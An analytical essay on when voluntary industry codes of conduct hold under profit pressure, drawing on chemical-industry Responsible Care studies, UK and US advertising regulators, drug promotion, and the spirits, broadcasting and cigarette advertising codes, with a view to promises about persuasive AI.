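# When industry codes of conduct hold under profit pressure, and what that predicts for persuasive AI

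## What is an industry code, and why would a firm keep a promise that costs it money?

An industry code of conduct is a written set of rules that firms agree to follow without a law requiring it. American brewers have one for how they market beer, and chemical makers have one for pollution and plant safety. Advertisers, direct marketers, payday lenders and online gambling firms have written codes about how they treat customers. Governments like codes because they get some restraint without passing a law, and firms usually prefer writing the rules to having them imposed. The difficult cases are codes that ask a firm to stop doing something profitable. Some of those promises have held and others have failed. Why they held or failed matters again now that companies selling conversational AI (chatbots, companions and personal agents that talk with users in ordinary language) are making promises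 about persuasion that could cost them revenue.

Industry codes are part of self-regulation, in which an industry makes its own rules and polices them, usually through a trade association or a body it funds. For example, the Hollywood studios' trade association runs the American system of film age ratings through an independent ratings board, without government involvement.

A legal backstop is a law or public regulator that can step in when a firm breaks or ignores the code. A builder's promise to come back and fix a leak, for example, is more reliable because the customer could go to court over it. American nuclear operators face a stronger backstop. They police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the institute has twice shown its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered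 a shutdown in one case.

Lucrative manipulation is a sales practice that makes money by bypassing customers' considered judgement, for example by hiding costs, pressing vulnerable people or exploiting compulsion. A gym might let people join online in two minutes but make them post a letter to leave. Some members then keep paying for months without having decided to stay, and the gym requires the letter to get those extra payments. A half-price January offer also sells memberships, but it isn't lucrative manipulation, because it works on customers who stop and think.

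Judging a code requires asking whether firms obeyed its words (compliance), whether the harmful practice shrank (effect), and whether the code lasted (durability). A code can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The American chemical industry's code required members to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. The firm would then comply with the code without reducing its chemical pollution.

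A code can even survive by becoming less effective, so its age is poor evidence that it restrains anybody. Buchanan and Barnett (2022), in *Inside the Velvet Glove*, followed a Canadian mining code through a period when membership was becoming less valuable to firms. The code survived by relaxing some of its demands, which they call hollowing, and stiffening others, which they call fortifying.

### Reasons to keep a costly promise

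Kindness alone is unlikely to make a firm keep a promise that costs it money. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, expects shareholders to remove managers who give up profit for the public's sake, or cheaper rivals to drive their firms out of business. A firm that keeps a costly promise therefore probably benefits from doing so.

The simplest benefit a firm can get from keeping a costly promise is a better reputation than its rivals. This only works if outsiders can tell the firms apart, and if they can, a well-behaved firm can profit from its own good conduct and has little need of a shared code. Codes are more useful when outsiders can't tell firms apart, because then the whole industry shares one reputation. When contaminated spinach made the news in the United States, sales of all salad products fell, including those of firms that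 had nothing to do with it.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tracks the share prices of other chemical firms over the five days after an accident at one firm's plant. In the early 1980s, an average accident reduced the value of firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the loss to these other firms rose to about 1.1% per accident. This gave every firm a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants.

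A related motive is to avoid a law. In the model from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), consumers find it expensive to organise politically, so firms can prevent a campaign for a law by restraining themselves first.

The blunt way to enforce a code is to penalise members that break it. Lenox collects some historical examples: New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised cheats. A modern trade association can do very little of this. Property law forbids cutting buoys, and competition law forbids most of the rest, since a group of rivals that fines or boycotts a member looks a lot like a cartel. Pitofsky's *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, supported well-meant codes but warned that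 the authorities would not accept ones designed to shut out innovative rivals. In practice the association can expel a member, but a member that fears expulsion can leave.

Outsiders sometimes have more power to enforce a code. Stephen Maurer argues in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* that private standards work when a few big customers refuse to buy from suppliers who ignore the standards, and when those suppliers have high fixed costs and thin margins. He credits private initiatives of this general kind with a 97% fall in dolphin deaths worldwide.

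Finally, some rules pay for themselves because they stop rivals from competing in ways that cost them all money. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes the fishermen of Port Lincoln, Australia, who cut their own catch limits and ended up with higher profits, lower costs and more lobsters. Each boat had been working harder to catch lobsters that another boat would otherwise have taken. Promises like this are the easiest to keep, and a firm should not get much moral credit for keeping them.

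### Free riding, with numbers

When a code gives a trade a good name or delays a law, every firm in the trade benefits, including those that break the code. This tempts firms to free ride, which means enjoying those benefits without bearing the code's cost.

Suppose ten firms each earn £10m from a bad practice, and a law against it would cost each firm £15m in total. If every firm follows an industry code that bans the practice, the government won't pass the law. Each firm that breaks the code raises the chance of the law by 10 percentage points.

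A firm that cheats brings in £10m but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a law that would cost it £15m, an expected cost of £1.5m. It therefore gains £8.5m by cheating, whatever the other nine firms do. All ten face the same choice, so all ten cheat, the law becomes certain, and each firm ends up £5m worse off than if everyone had complied. Each firm has calculated its own gain correctly, but its accounts leave out the £1.5m of expected cost that its cheating imposes on each of its nine rivals, £13.5m in total.

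A penalty can fix this if it is big enough:

penalty × chance of detection > gain from cheating − the cheat's own share of the added legal risk

With ten firms, the right-hand side is £10m − £1.5m = £8.5m. If the association catches one cheat in four, the penalty has to exceed £34m, more than three times what the practice earns. The required penalty is smaller when there are fewer firms, because each firm bears more of the risk it creates. The table again assumes that the law is certain to pass if everyone cheats.

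| Firms in the trade | Each cheat adds to the chance of a law | Expected cost to the cheat itself | Expected penalty needed | Penalty needed at a 25% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | £1.5m | over £8.5m | over £34m |
| 5 | 20 points | £3m | over £7m | over £28m |
| 2 | 50 points | £7.5m | over £2.5m | over £10m |

*Self-Regulation of Pollution* (Garvie and Panunzi, 1997) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which cleaner production lets firms charge more and voluntary codes do best in highly concentrated industries. But having few firms isn't enough, because even the two firms in the bottom row both cheat if nobody penalises them. The threat of a law isn't enough either unless the law is very severe. To keep ten firms honest with no penalty for cheating, it would have to cost each of them more than £100m.

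The example depends heavily on the assumption that each firm that cheats adds the same amount of risk. If the government instead tolerates five cheats and legislates at the sixth, five firms can cheat while the other five comply, because any complier that switched would gain £10m but trigger a law that would cost it £15m. The code survives with only half the firms obeying it, and their compliance protects the cheats from the law too. Everyone cheating is also a stable outcome, since no firm could then prevent the law by complying alone. Something like the half-obeyed code seems to happen in the chemical industry.

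### The test case: Responsible Care

After Bhopal, American chemical firms had a poor public image. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in polls, most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a set of ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, and required every member to sign up.

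The code had no real enforcement. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Firms set their own targets, assessed their own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with the chief executive's signature on it. Nobody from outside had to check. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

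This made the programme a nearly ideal test for King and Lenox, who wanted to know whether peer pressure and shared values could sustain a code without punishment. They also had unusually good data, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. Their study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

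The firms that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, as one would expect of firms with the most reputation to lose. They were also dirtier than comparable firms that stayed out. They did not clean up faster after joining, and in the straightforward comparison they improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 the rest of the industry sped up, while members kept their old pace.

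When King and Lenox used a stricter method that removes fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the code made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions nearly halved over the decade, but a press release crediting Responsible Care for that progress would have been misleading.

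Later work with more data found worse results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of membership from the fact that dirtier firms chose to join. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year.

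But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that membership in the programme cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A different method also showed a reduction, but of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that accidents are expensive for the firm and everybody notices them, so a safety code mostly helps a firm do what it already wants to do. Slow emissions from a chimney cost the owner little, so the code was asking firms to reduce them at the expense of profit.

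The free riding shows up in share prices too. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, the damage one firm's accident did to its rivals' share prices became negligible. Non-members were protected as much as members, without paying for it. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox found evidence that members participated to keep a generally useful institution alive, rather than for some benefit reserved for participants. The five honest firms in the second version of the example are in roughly the same position. Lenox suspects that giants such as Dow and DuPont were bearing the burden for the rest.

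### Do sanctions and inspectors fix it?

King and Lenox concluded that a code probably needs explicit sanctions, backed by outsiders who know enough to judge. The direct evidence on sanctions is suggestive but thin. Lenox reports that he and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes covering over 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Only the programmes with a history of expelling members avoided attracting the heavy polluters. But the four programmes differ in many other ways, and Lenox offers the link to expulsion as speculation.

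Outside verification did badly in a much better test. A draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the chemical association added voluntary peer review in 1996, redesigned the programme in 2002, and from 2005 required every member to be certified by independent auditors, with the first round due by the end of 2007. King has said his research with Lenox helped prompt the reform, and wrote that newer work seemed to show it was working. But the paper he cited came out in 2005, too early to measure the effect of mandatory certification.

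The studies that could measure the effect of certification did not detect one. In the journal version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and detected no effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect.

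The likely reason is that auditors checked only whether a firm had a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so it could pass whatever its emissions. The penalty formula suggests a second problem. Better inspection raises the chance of detection, but the expected penalty stays near zero if the penalty itself is near zero, and as of 2000 the association had not expelled any member for non-compliance.

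The law seems to do more. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities kept their self-regulation promises more often when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They also kept them more often when they had promised without an explicit threat, so threatening a firm may produce a promise it doesn't keep. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found the same divide among facilities that volunteered to report their own violations. Toxic accidents fell at those with clean records, but there was no sign of improvement at those with bad ones.

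## Why do most advertisers obey the bodies that police misleading adverts?

Responsible Care asked chemical firms to cut pollution at their own expense and didn't punish the ones that failed, so its poor record isn't very surprising. The bodies that police misleading adverts, such as the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in the UK and the National Advertising Division (NAD) in the United States, can't fine anyone either, yet most advertisers who lose a case obey the ruling.

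### How a complaint moves through the ASA

The British advertising industry began regulating itself in 1961. Its trade bodies sit on the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes a code requiring adverts to be legal, decent, honest and truthful. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges adverts against that code.

Advertisers pay for the system through a levy of 0.1% on the cost of advertising space, so a £1,000 poster campaign contributes £1. The levy is voluntary, but media agencies add it to their clients' invoices automatically. According to *Our funding*, the ASA doesn't know which advertisers pay. It therefore can't favour its funders, and advertisers who refuse to pay still face its rulings.

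Anyone can complain to the ASA for free. Under its *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, a business complaining about a rival normally has to write to the rival first, allow it five working days to reply, and accept that the ASA will name the complainant.

ASA staff then sort the complaints. They close a case if the advert doesn't appear to break the code, or if the problem is too small to justify the work. For a minor breach, they send the advertiser a letter of advice. If the breach is more serious but still simple, they open an informal investigation, which ends when the advertiser agrees to change or withdraw the advert. In these cases the ASA publishes the advertiser's name but makes no ruling.

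Other cases get a formal investigation. Suppose a broadband company advertises itself as the fastest in Britain. The ASA writes to the company, which has seven working days to send its evidence. The company must prove its claim, because the code requires advertisers to hold documents supporting any claim that evidence could prove or disprove. Staff draft a recommendation, both sides comment on it, and the ASA Council decides without a hearing. Two-thirds of the Council's 12 members have no background in advertising.

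If the Council rules against the company, the company must amend or withdraw the advert and confirm in writing that it will comply. Journalists see the ruling before the ASA publishes it on its website, where it stays for five years. Either side has 21 days to ask an independent reviewer to look at the case, but the Council makes the final decision.

### When an advertiser refuses

If an advertiser ignores a ruling, CAP's compliance team contacts it and typically gives it 24 hours to comply, according to CAP's *Non-broadcast compliance procedures*. After that, the team can ask whoever is carrying the advert to take it down.

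Newspapers and social media platforms act as gatekeepers because they can stop a rule-breaker from reaching customers by refusing its adverts. Media owners belong to the trade bodies that make up the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), and their terms for accepting adverts usually refer to its code. Amazon, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have volunteered to remove adverts quickly when CAP notifies them of a clear-cut breach. An advertiser can ignore a ruling against it, but it would struggle to run a national campaign if media owners refused to sell it space.

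Controls on television and radio adverts are tighter, and they aren't really voluntary. Parliament made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for standards in broadcast adverts, and Ofcom contracted the work out to the ASA and to CAP's broadcasting counterpart, BCAP. CAP and BCAP explain in their review of gambling advertising that broadcasters' licences oblige them to observe the code. Clearcast checks television adverts before they air, and Radiocentre does the same for radio. A misleading television advert therefore has to get past people whose industry would be in trouble with Ofcom for showing it.

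For misleading adverts elsewhere, the legal backstop is Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. According to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* page, the ASA chooses which cases to refer, and Trading Standards then decides independently whether to act.

### How NAD differs

NAD is more like a private court for companies. It is part of a non-profit organisation, BBB National Programs. A company pays a filing fee to challenge a rival's advert, both sides submit arguments and evidence, and NAD's lawyers decide which claims the advertiser should change or drop. The loser can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, which heard eight appeals in 2025 and upheld NAD's decision every time.

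An NAD decision is formally only a recommendation. If an advertiser won't take part or won't follow the decision, NAD refers it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the public regulator that enforces American advertising law. In September 2025, for example, it referred a skincare company that had advertised its sun cream as safer than conventional sunscreen. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Primally Pure to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) says NAD did so because the company failed to send a substantive reply. The FTC reviews such referrals but doesn't have to act on them.

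### How many obey?

The latest British figures, in the ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context*, show that it resolved 40,119 complaints concerning 25,397 adverts that year. Each advert counts as one case, however many people complained about it.

| What happened to the case in 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Closed without an investigation | 22,220 |
| Informal investigation | 2,794 |
| Formal investigation | 383 |
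| Formal investigation, complaint upheld at least in part | 279 |

ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* also counts 22,383 adverts that advertisers amended or removed because of their work. This figure and the 25,397 adverts that people complained about cover different sets of adverts, so their ratio of almost 90% is not a success rate. Investigations led to changes in only about 3,000 cases. Most of the other amended or removed adverts must have come through different routes, such as CAP's own sweeps for clear-cut breaches.

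A better measure of compliance is the share of formal investigations that the ASA managed to enforce. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* puts this at 96%, just short of its 97% target. ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* gives 92% for the first half of 2024. Both rates are high, but they cover a few hundred advertisers a year who had already been investigated.

It is harder to measure how many advertisers obey before anyone complains. In early 2025 the ASA collected nearly 6,000 paid online adverts for alcohol and related products, and used language models and human experts to check them. It judged that 96% appeared to follow the alcohol rules (the match with the enforcement figure is a coincidence). But 48% of the adverts it assessed for alcohol-free drinks had possible problems, often because they didn't state the alcohol content clearly. The ASA produced all of these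 figures itself, and it has an interest in looking effective.

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that NAD closed 143 cases in the United States that year and referred 12 of them, or about 8%, to the government. The advertisers in the other 92% did not necessarily obey, because a case can close before anyone knows whether the advertiser changed its adverts. NAD checks some cases afterwards, and at least four of the 24 follow-ups it closed in 2025 ended in a referral.

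### Why obeying is cheap

A ruling bans an advert but doesn't stop the company from selling the product. The broadband company has to stop calling itself the fastest, but next week it can sell the same service at the same price with a different slogan. In the penalty formula, the gain from cheating is therefore only the extra profit that the misleading advert earns over the best honest one.

Obeying a ruling often costs an advertiser nothing, because the campaign has already ended. Suppose a false claim brings in an extra £50,000 a week over a 12-week campaign. The ASA's target for a formal investigation of a misleading advert is 115 working days, or 23 weeks. If someone complains on the first day and the ASA takes the full 23 weeks, the ruling arrives 11 weeks after the campaign ends, and the company keeps the full £600,000. An informal investigation has a target of seven weeks, so it would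 cost the company the last five weeks of extra income, or £250,000. The ASA can ask an advertiser to suspend an advert during an investigation, but only does so in exceptional circumstances.

A firm gives up very little by promising not to repeat a campaign that has already finished, so the 96% enforcement rate is less impressive than it looks. The ruling matters more for the next campaign. Once the Council has ruled on a claim, CAP can treat a similar advert as a clear-cut breach and demand its removal within days. It can also send a notice to every firm in the sector, usually giving them a month to comply. A trick may therefore work only once, and a company that gives it up has less reason to worry that its rivals will keep using it.

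In the United States, competitors bring most of the complaints about misleading adverts. They brought 106 of the 143 cases that the National Advertising Division (NAD) closed in 2025, while NAD's own monitoring produced 34, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. A competitor knows the product well enough to spot a false claim and loses sales because of it, so it is willing to pay the fee to bring a case. It also has a reason to keep watching afterwards. AT&T brought eight of the closed cases against another phone company, T-Mobile. Three of these were follow-ups on earlier decisions, and another ended in a referral to the government. Nobody had a comparable incentive to catch a chemical company that was polluting more than it had promised.

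Complaints from competitors can't explain the British record, though, because ASA and CAP describe the complaints they receive as "overwhelmingly from the public". The ASA partly makes up for this by checking adverts itself. Its monitoring software scanned nearly 60 million online adverts in 2025, and proactive work took up 45% of its resources, up from 5% in 2012.

Companies also have little reason to complain about a misleading practice they share with their rivals. A phone company will complain about a false claim that takes its customers. But if every phone company hides the same fee in small print, any company that complained would have to fix its own adverts too.

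The industry's preferred explanation is trust. James Best, the chair of CAP, argues in the annual report that honest advertisers benefit when audiences "trust, and therefore respond to," advertising. This is probably true, but dishonest advertisers can free ride on that trust. Trust helps to explain why the industry funds the ASA, especially when the price is £1 in every £1,000, but not why a particular firm would drop a profitable false claim.

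### Adverts that nobody has to accept

The system was built for adverts in space that somebody else owns, but much modern advertising appears on companies' own websites and social media accounts, where there is no media owner to turn an advert away. In the first half of 2025, 84% of the adverts that advertisers amended or withdrew after action by the ASA and CAP were unpaid adverts of this kind.

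The ASA doesn't pursue every complaint. A campaign group, the New Weather Institute (2025), quotes a letter in which the ASA declined to investigate an advert because it was in unpaid space and few people had seen it. The group also describes a complaint about a Twitter video by the American oil company Chevron, which the ASA couldn't act on because neither the advertiser nor the platform was based in the UK.

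The levy that funds the ASA has the same problem, because it depends on media agencies and many online advertisers buy directly from the platforms. CAP cites industry figures of over £14bn for UK spending on search advertising in 2023 and nearly £13bn for online display. A 0.1% levy on those two alone would raise about £27m, but the ASA's *2025 Financial Report* (2026) shows £11.1m of levy income from all media. Google and Meta have given the system extra interim funding while the industry looks for a permanent fix, so the ASA now depends partly on money from two of the gatekeepers whose cooperation it needs.

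The weakness is clearest in influencers' paid posts. Companies pay influencers to recommend products to their social media followers, and the code requires the influencer to label such posts clearly, for example with the word "Ad". The ASA published its first study of these labels in 2021. It covered 122 British Instagram accounts and found that 65% of their adverts had no clear label, according to the ASA's later *Influencer ad disclosure report*.

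The ASA's follow-up, published in May 2025, covered 509 accounts on Instagram and TikTok. About 57% of the adverts followed the rules, 9% had an unclear label, and 34% had no label. This compliance rate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the first study didn't include TikTok. The second sample also deliberately included influencers whom the ASA had flagged before, according to the ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media*. They may break the rules more often than average, or may have become more careful after a warning. Compliance was particularly low in travel and fashion, and the ASA checked travel influencers' posts again in November 2025.

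Few of the pressures that make other advertisers obey apply to influencers. No broadcaster checks their posts, and there are so many influencers that any one of them has little effect on the chance of a new law. Labelling adverts also hurts their sales more than dropping a slogan would, because a hidden advert sells partly by looking like a friend's honest recommendation, and a label weakens that effect on every post they make. Followers often can't protect themselves. Research for the ASA in 2025 found that many people feel confident about spotting these adverts, but that their confidence doesn't consistently match their accuracy.

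Major brands, and not only careless amateurs, publish adverts that are hard to recognise as adverts. *Gambling advertising* (Woodhouse, 2024) cites a University of Bristol study which found that 92% of 391 content-marketing adverts by major gambling brands were not clearly identifiable as adverts.

The ASA replies that compliance has improved a lot since its first study, that its research shows clear labels work, and that influencers, brands, agencies and platforms all have more to do. In the United States, BBB National Programs has announced an institute to train and certify influencers. Training will help influencers who don't know the rules, but it is less likely to change the behaviour of those who leave the label off because the post sells better without it.

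### Drug promotion: rulings without much of a price

Prescription drugs are a harder test, because a misleading claim to doctors can be worth a lot of money. In Sweden and the UK, the drug industry's own bodies police how companies promote their medicines. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden 2004–2012* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) covers nine years of their rulings. The Swedish bodies found breaches in 536 cases and the British body in 597, which is more than one a week in each country. Most of the breaches concerned misleading promotion.

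Unlike the ASA, these bodies do make companies pay. The charges averaged €447,000 a year in Sweden and €765,000 in the UK, or about 0.014% and 0.0051% of the industry's annual sales. The average charge per breach was very roughly €7,500 in Sweden and €11,500 in the UK, which is trivial for a company with a successful drug.

The chance of detection probably matters too. Active monitoring by the industry's own bodies produced 47% of the complaints in Sweden and only 0.2% in the UK. Judging by sales, the British market was nearly five times as large, yet the British body found only 11% more breaches. British companies may have broken the rules less often, or the number of adverts may not rise in line with sales. The simpler explanation is that Sweden found more breaches relative to sales because its industry bodies actively looked for them.

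The industry can reasonably argue that one breach a week is small next to the volume of promotion that drug companies put out. Besides imposing a charge, the British body can audit a company or reprimand it publicly, which ought to worry a firm that depends on doctors' good opinion. But seven companies committed serious breaches more than ten times each. In nine of the 40 serious cases involving diabetes and urology drugs that Zetterqvist and colleagues examined closely, the company had broken an undertaking it gave after an earlier ruling.

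## What happened when advertising codes limited the sale of a profitable product?

When the ASA bans a slogan, the advertiser can replace it and keep selling. Some advertising codes cost firms more because they close off a whole way of reaching customers. American distillers stayed off television for 48 years, and American broadcasters limited how many adverts they showed. Cigarette makers promised not to appeal to the young, and food companies promised to advertise only healthier products to children. All of these promises involved a lot of money, and firms kept some of them for decades.

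### The distillers who stayed off the air

In 1936, three years after Prohibition ended, American distillers agreed not to advertise on the radio, though no law required it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* describes this as a conciliatory gesture by an industry in a weak political position. The distillers voluntarily extended the ban to television in 1948, reasoning that it was just "radio with pictures".

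The ban lasted so long partly because nobody could break it in secret. A chemical plant can emit more than its owner promised without the neighbours noticing, but viewers would see a whiskey advert on television, so the chance of detection in the penalty formula was close to 100%.

The ban probably also cost distillers little. They could still advertise in print, and they spent $87.8m on publicity in the first half of 1996. Much of that money went toward competing with one another for market share. If one whiskey maker had advertised on television, its rivals would have had to follow, and they might all have sold about the same amount of whiskey with much bigger advertising bills. Like the lobster fishermen of Port Lincoln, the distillers may have saved money by restraining one another.

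Broadcasters had their own reason to be careful. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had no power over liquor adverts, but it licensed American stations, and they didn't want to annoy it. A sales executive at one station that planned to show liquor adverts told the Los Angeles Times that once the FCC started talking, "that could change everything" (*TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram*).

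The ban kept distillers from using television to take customers from one another, but brewers and winemakers were still free to advertise, and beer companies could take customers from all the distillers. Suppose a television campaign would win a distiller 100 new customers. If 95 of them would come from other distillers, the trade as a whole would lose only five customers by banning the campaign. If 50 would come from beer, it would lose at least 50. By 1996 sales of spirits had been falling for 15 years. Beer adverts may not have caused the fall, but distillers could plausibly blame them, and a ban that had once saved them money had started to look as if it was costing them money.

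The distiller Seagram broke the ban by advertising Crown Royal whisky on a cable channel in March 1996 and on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas, that June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996), Seagram complained that the ban penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions.

Seagram wasn't the first to advertise spirits on television. Domecq had advertised brandy on Spanish-language television over the years with less controversy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. The trade could probably overlook one brandy on Spanish-language channels more easily than a famous whisky on an NBC station.

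President Clinton urged the industry to keep the ban, and Congressman Joseph Kennedy proposed writing it into law, according to the Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*. Neither changed the outcome. The distillers' trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, dropped the ban on 7 November 1996, eight months after Seagram's first cable advert. By April 1998, Seagram's adverts had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported.

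The threat of a law turned out to be weak. In July 1997 two FCC commissioners tried to open an inquiry into liquor adverts, but the attempt failed on a 2–2 vote. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press holds that the Supreme Court opened the way for liquor adverts with its 1996 decision in *44 Liquormart*, which overturned a state ban on advertising liquor prices. That decision came in May, two months after Seagram's first advert, so it can't have started the revolt, but it might help explain why nobody managed to stop it.

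Distillers outside America probably shared Seagram's complaint. British distillers had kept branded spirits off commercial television since it began, and Goldberg (1995) reported in *Ban on Advertising Spirits to Be Lifted* that they were about to abandon the restriction too.

The distillers' code still exists, but without the broadcast ban. The Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi-Annual Code Report* for late 2005 claimed that members had complied with 100% of its review board's decisions "throughout the decades". That may well be true, but compliance is easier when the association drops the rule its members most want to break. The council now lists its 1996 decision to drop the ban as a milestone in the code's history.

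### A limit on adverts that made money for broadcasters

From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the trade association for American stations, ran a code for television. Its best-known rules limited advertising time. A station affiliated with a big network could show up to nine and a half minutes of commercials per hour in prime time, and up to 16 minutes per hour the rest of the day. Other rules limited the number of commercial breaks and barred companies from advertising two products in a commercial shorter than a minute.

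This code had better enforcement than most. The NAB monitored stations, held hearings, and could suspend offenders, which then lost the right to display its Seal of Good Practice. The networks also required national advertisers' commercials to meet the code. By 1978 over 65% of commercial stations had signed up, and they accounted for an estimated 85% of all viewing.

Showing fewer adverts sounds like a sacrifice, but it needn't be one. Advertisers compete for airtime, so if every station sells less of it, the price goes up. Here are some invented figures for one prime-time hour:

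| | Minutes sold | Price per minute | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | $100,000 | $1.2m |
| Every station keeps to the limit | 9.5 | $140,000 | $1.33m |
| One station cheats while the others comply | 12 | about $140,000 | about $1.68m |

In this example, each station earns an extra $130,000 an hour under the limit. A station can earn another $350,000 by cheating, so the code needed monitoring and a seal that cheating stations could lose. Viewers see fewer adverts, and advertisers bear the cost of the limit.

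The US Department of Justice took a similar view and sued the NAB in June 1979, arguing that the rules restricted the supply of commercial time and so raised its price, which hurt advertisers and their customers. The NAB replied that the rules protected viewers from too many commercials, which was probably also true.

In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, Judge Greene (1982) held that the benefit to viewers was no defence, even if it was real. He relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cut-price engineering would be shoddy. The Supreme Court replied that judges could consider only the effect on competition, because Congress had already decided that competition was in the public interest.

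The code was doing what a good code should do, but from the outside, a public-spirited agreement to sell fewer advertising minutes looks the same as a cartel's. Nearly any cartel could point to some public benefit, and a court that accepted such arguments would have to decide which price rises were worth it. Greene thought only Congress could make that kind of exception.

The NAB also argued that its code was voluntary. Greene rejected this too, partly because the NAB enforced the code well. He wrote that it had "more visible sanctions than the usual anticompetitive agreement". The penalties a code needs to deter free riders can therefore count against it in court.

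The NAB's own documents weakened its position. Its manual had described self-regulation as "insurance" for stations' profits, and code officials had written that one proposed reduction in advertising time offered "obvious revenue opportunities for all". NAB officials swore that their only concern had been the viewers.

Greene struck down only one rule outright, the ban on advertising two products in a short commercial. It forced some companies to buy a full minute when they wanted 30 seconds, and on a popular programme the extra time could cost well over $100,000. He sent the limits on advertising time to trial because he thought airtime might have been scarce even without them, since an hour has only 60 minutes and the FCC expected stations to serve the public interest.

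That trial never happened, so no court established that the limits raised prices. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the NAB agreed to a settlement in July 1982. It would drop all the rules the government had challenged and never adopt new ones on the quantity, length or placement of adverts. Each station could still set its own limit, but a station that did so alone would lose revenue without getting the higher price that a joint limit could bring.

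The FCC had approved of some of these limits before another part of the government sued to abolish them. In 1974 it described the limits for children's programmes as comparable to rules it would have considered imposing itself. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992) names competition law and free riding as the two main obstacles to trade codes, and suggests that associations ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for official guidance on what they may do.

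### The cigarette code

Before discussing a joint advertising code, the cigarette companies quietly checked with the Justice Department that it wouldn't prosecute them. By the time they announced the code in the spring of 1964, the Surgeon General had published a report on smoking and cancer, and the FTC was preparing to require health warnings.

The code was strict on paper. Time magazine reported that the nine big manufacturers would stop using athletes' testimonials and models who looked younger than 25, and stop advertising in college newspapers. Adverts could not present smoking as essential to "social prominence, distinction, success or sexual attraction". An independent administrator, the former New Jersey governor Robert Meyner, could veto any advert, and a company that ignored the veto faced a fine of up to $100,000.

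In *Decision and Aftermath* (1966), Larry Pontius, who had worked in advertising, compared adverts from before and after the code took effect on 1 January 1965. *Decision and Aftermath* reports that the code's administrator, Meyner, said he had demanded changes to a majority of the adverts that companies sent him, covering more than 150 brands. But the changes were mostly small.

For example, one Camel commercial showed the crew of a weather plane flying through a hurricane, then relaxing with a cigarette. To satisfy Meyner, the company kept the pictures but recorded a new script that presented the flight as routine work. Pontius puts the cost at about $400. The makers of Newport changed their claim from "smokes fresher" to "tastes fresher".

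One of the bigger changes left smokers with less information. American Tobacco stopped printing the amounts of tar and nicotine on its Carlton cigarettes to comply with Meyner's reading of the code. Its new adverts just called Carlton "light" and "mild". Most smokers would have understood those words as a claim about health, but they couldn't check it without the numbers.

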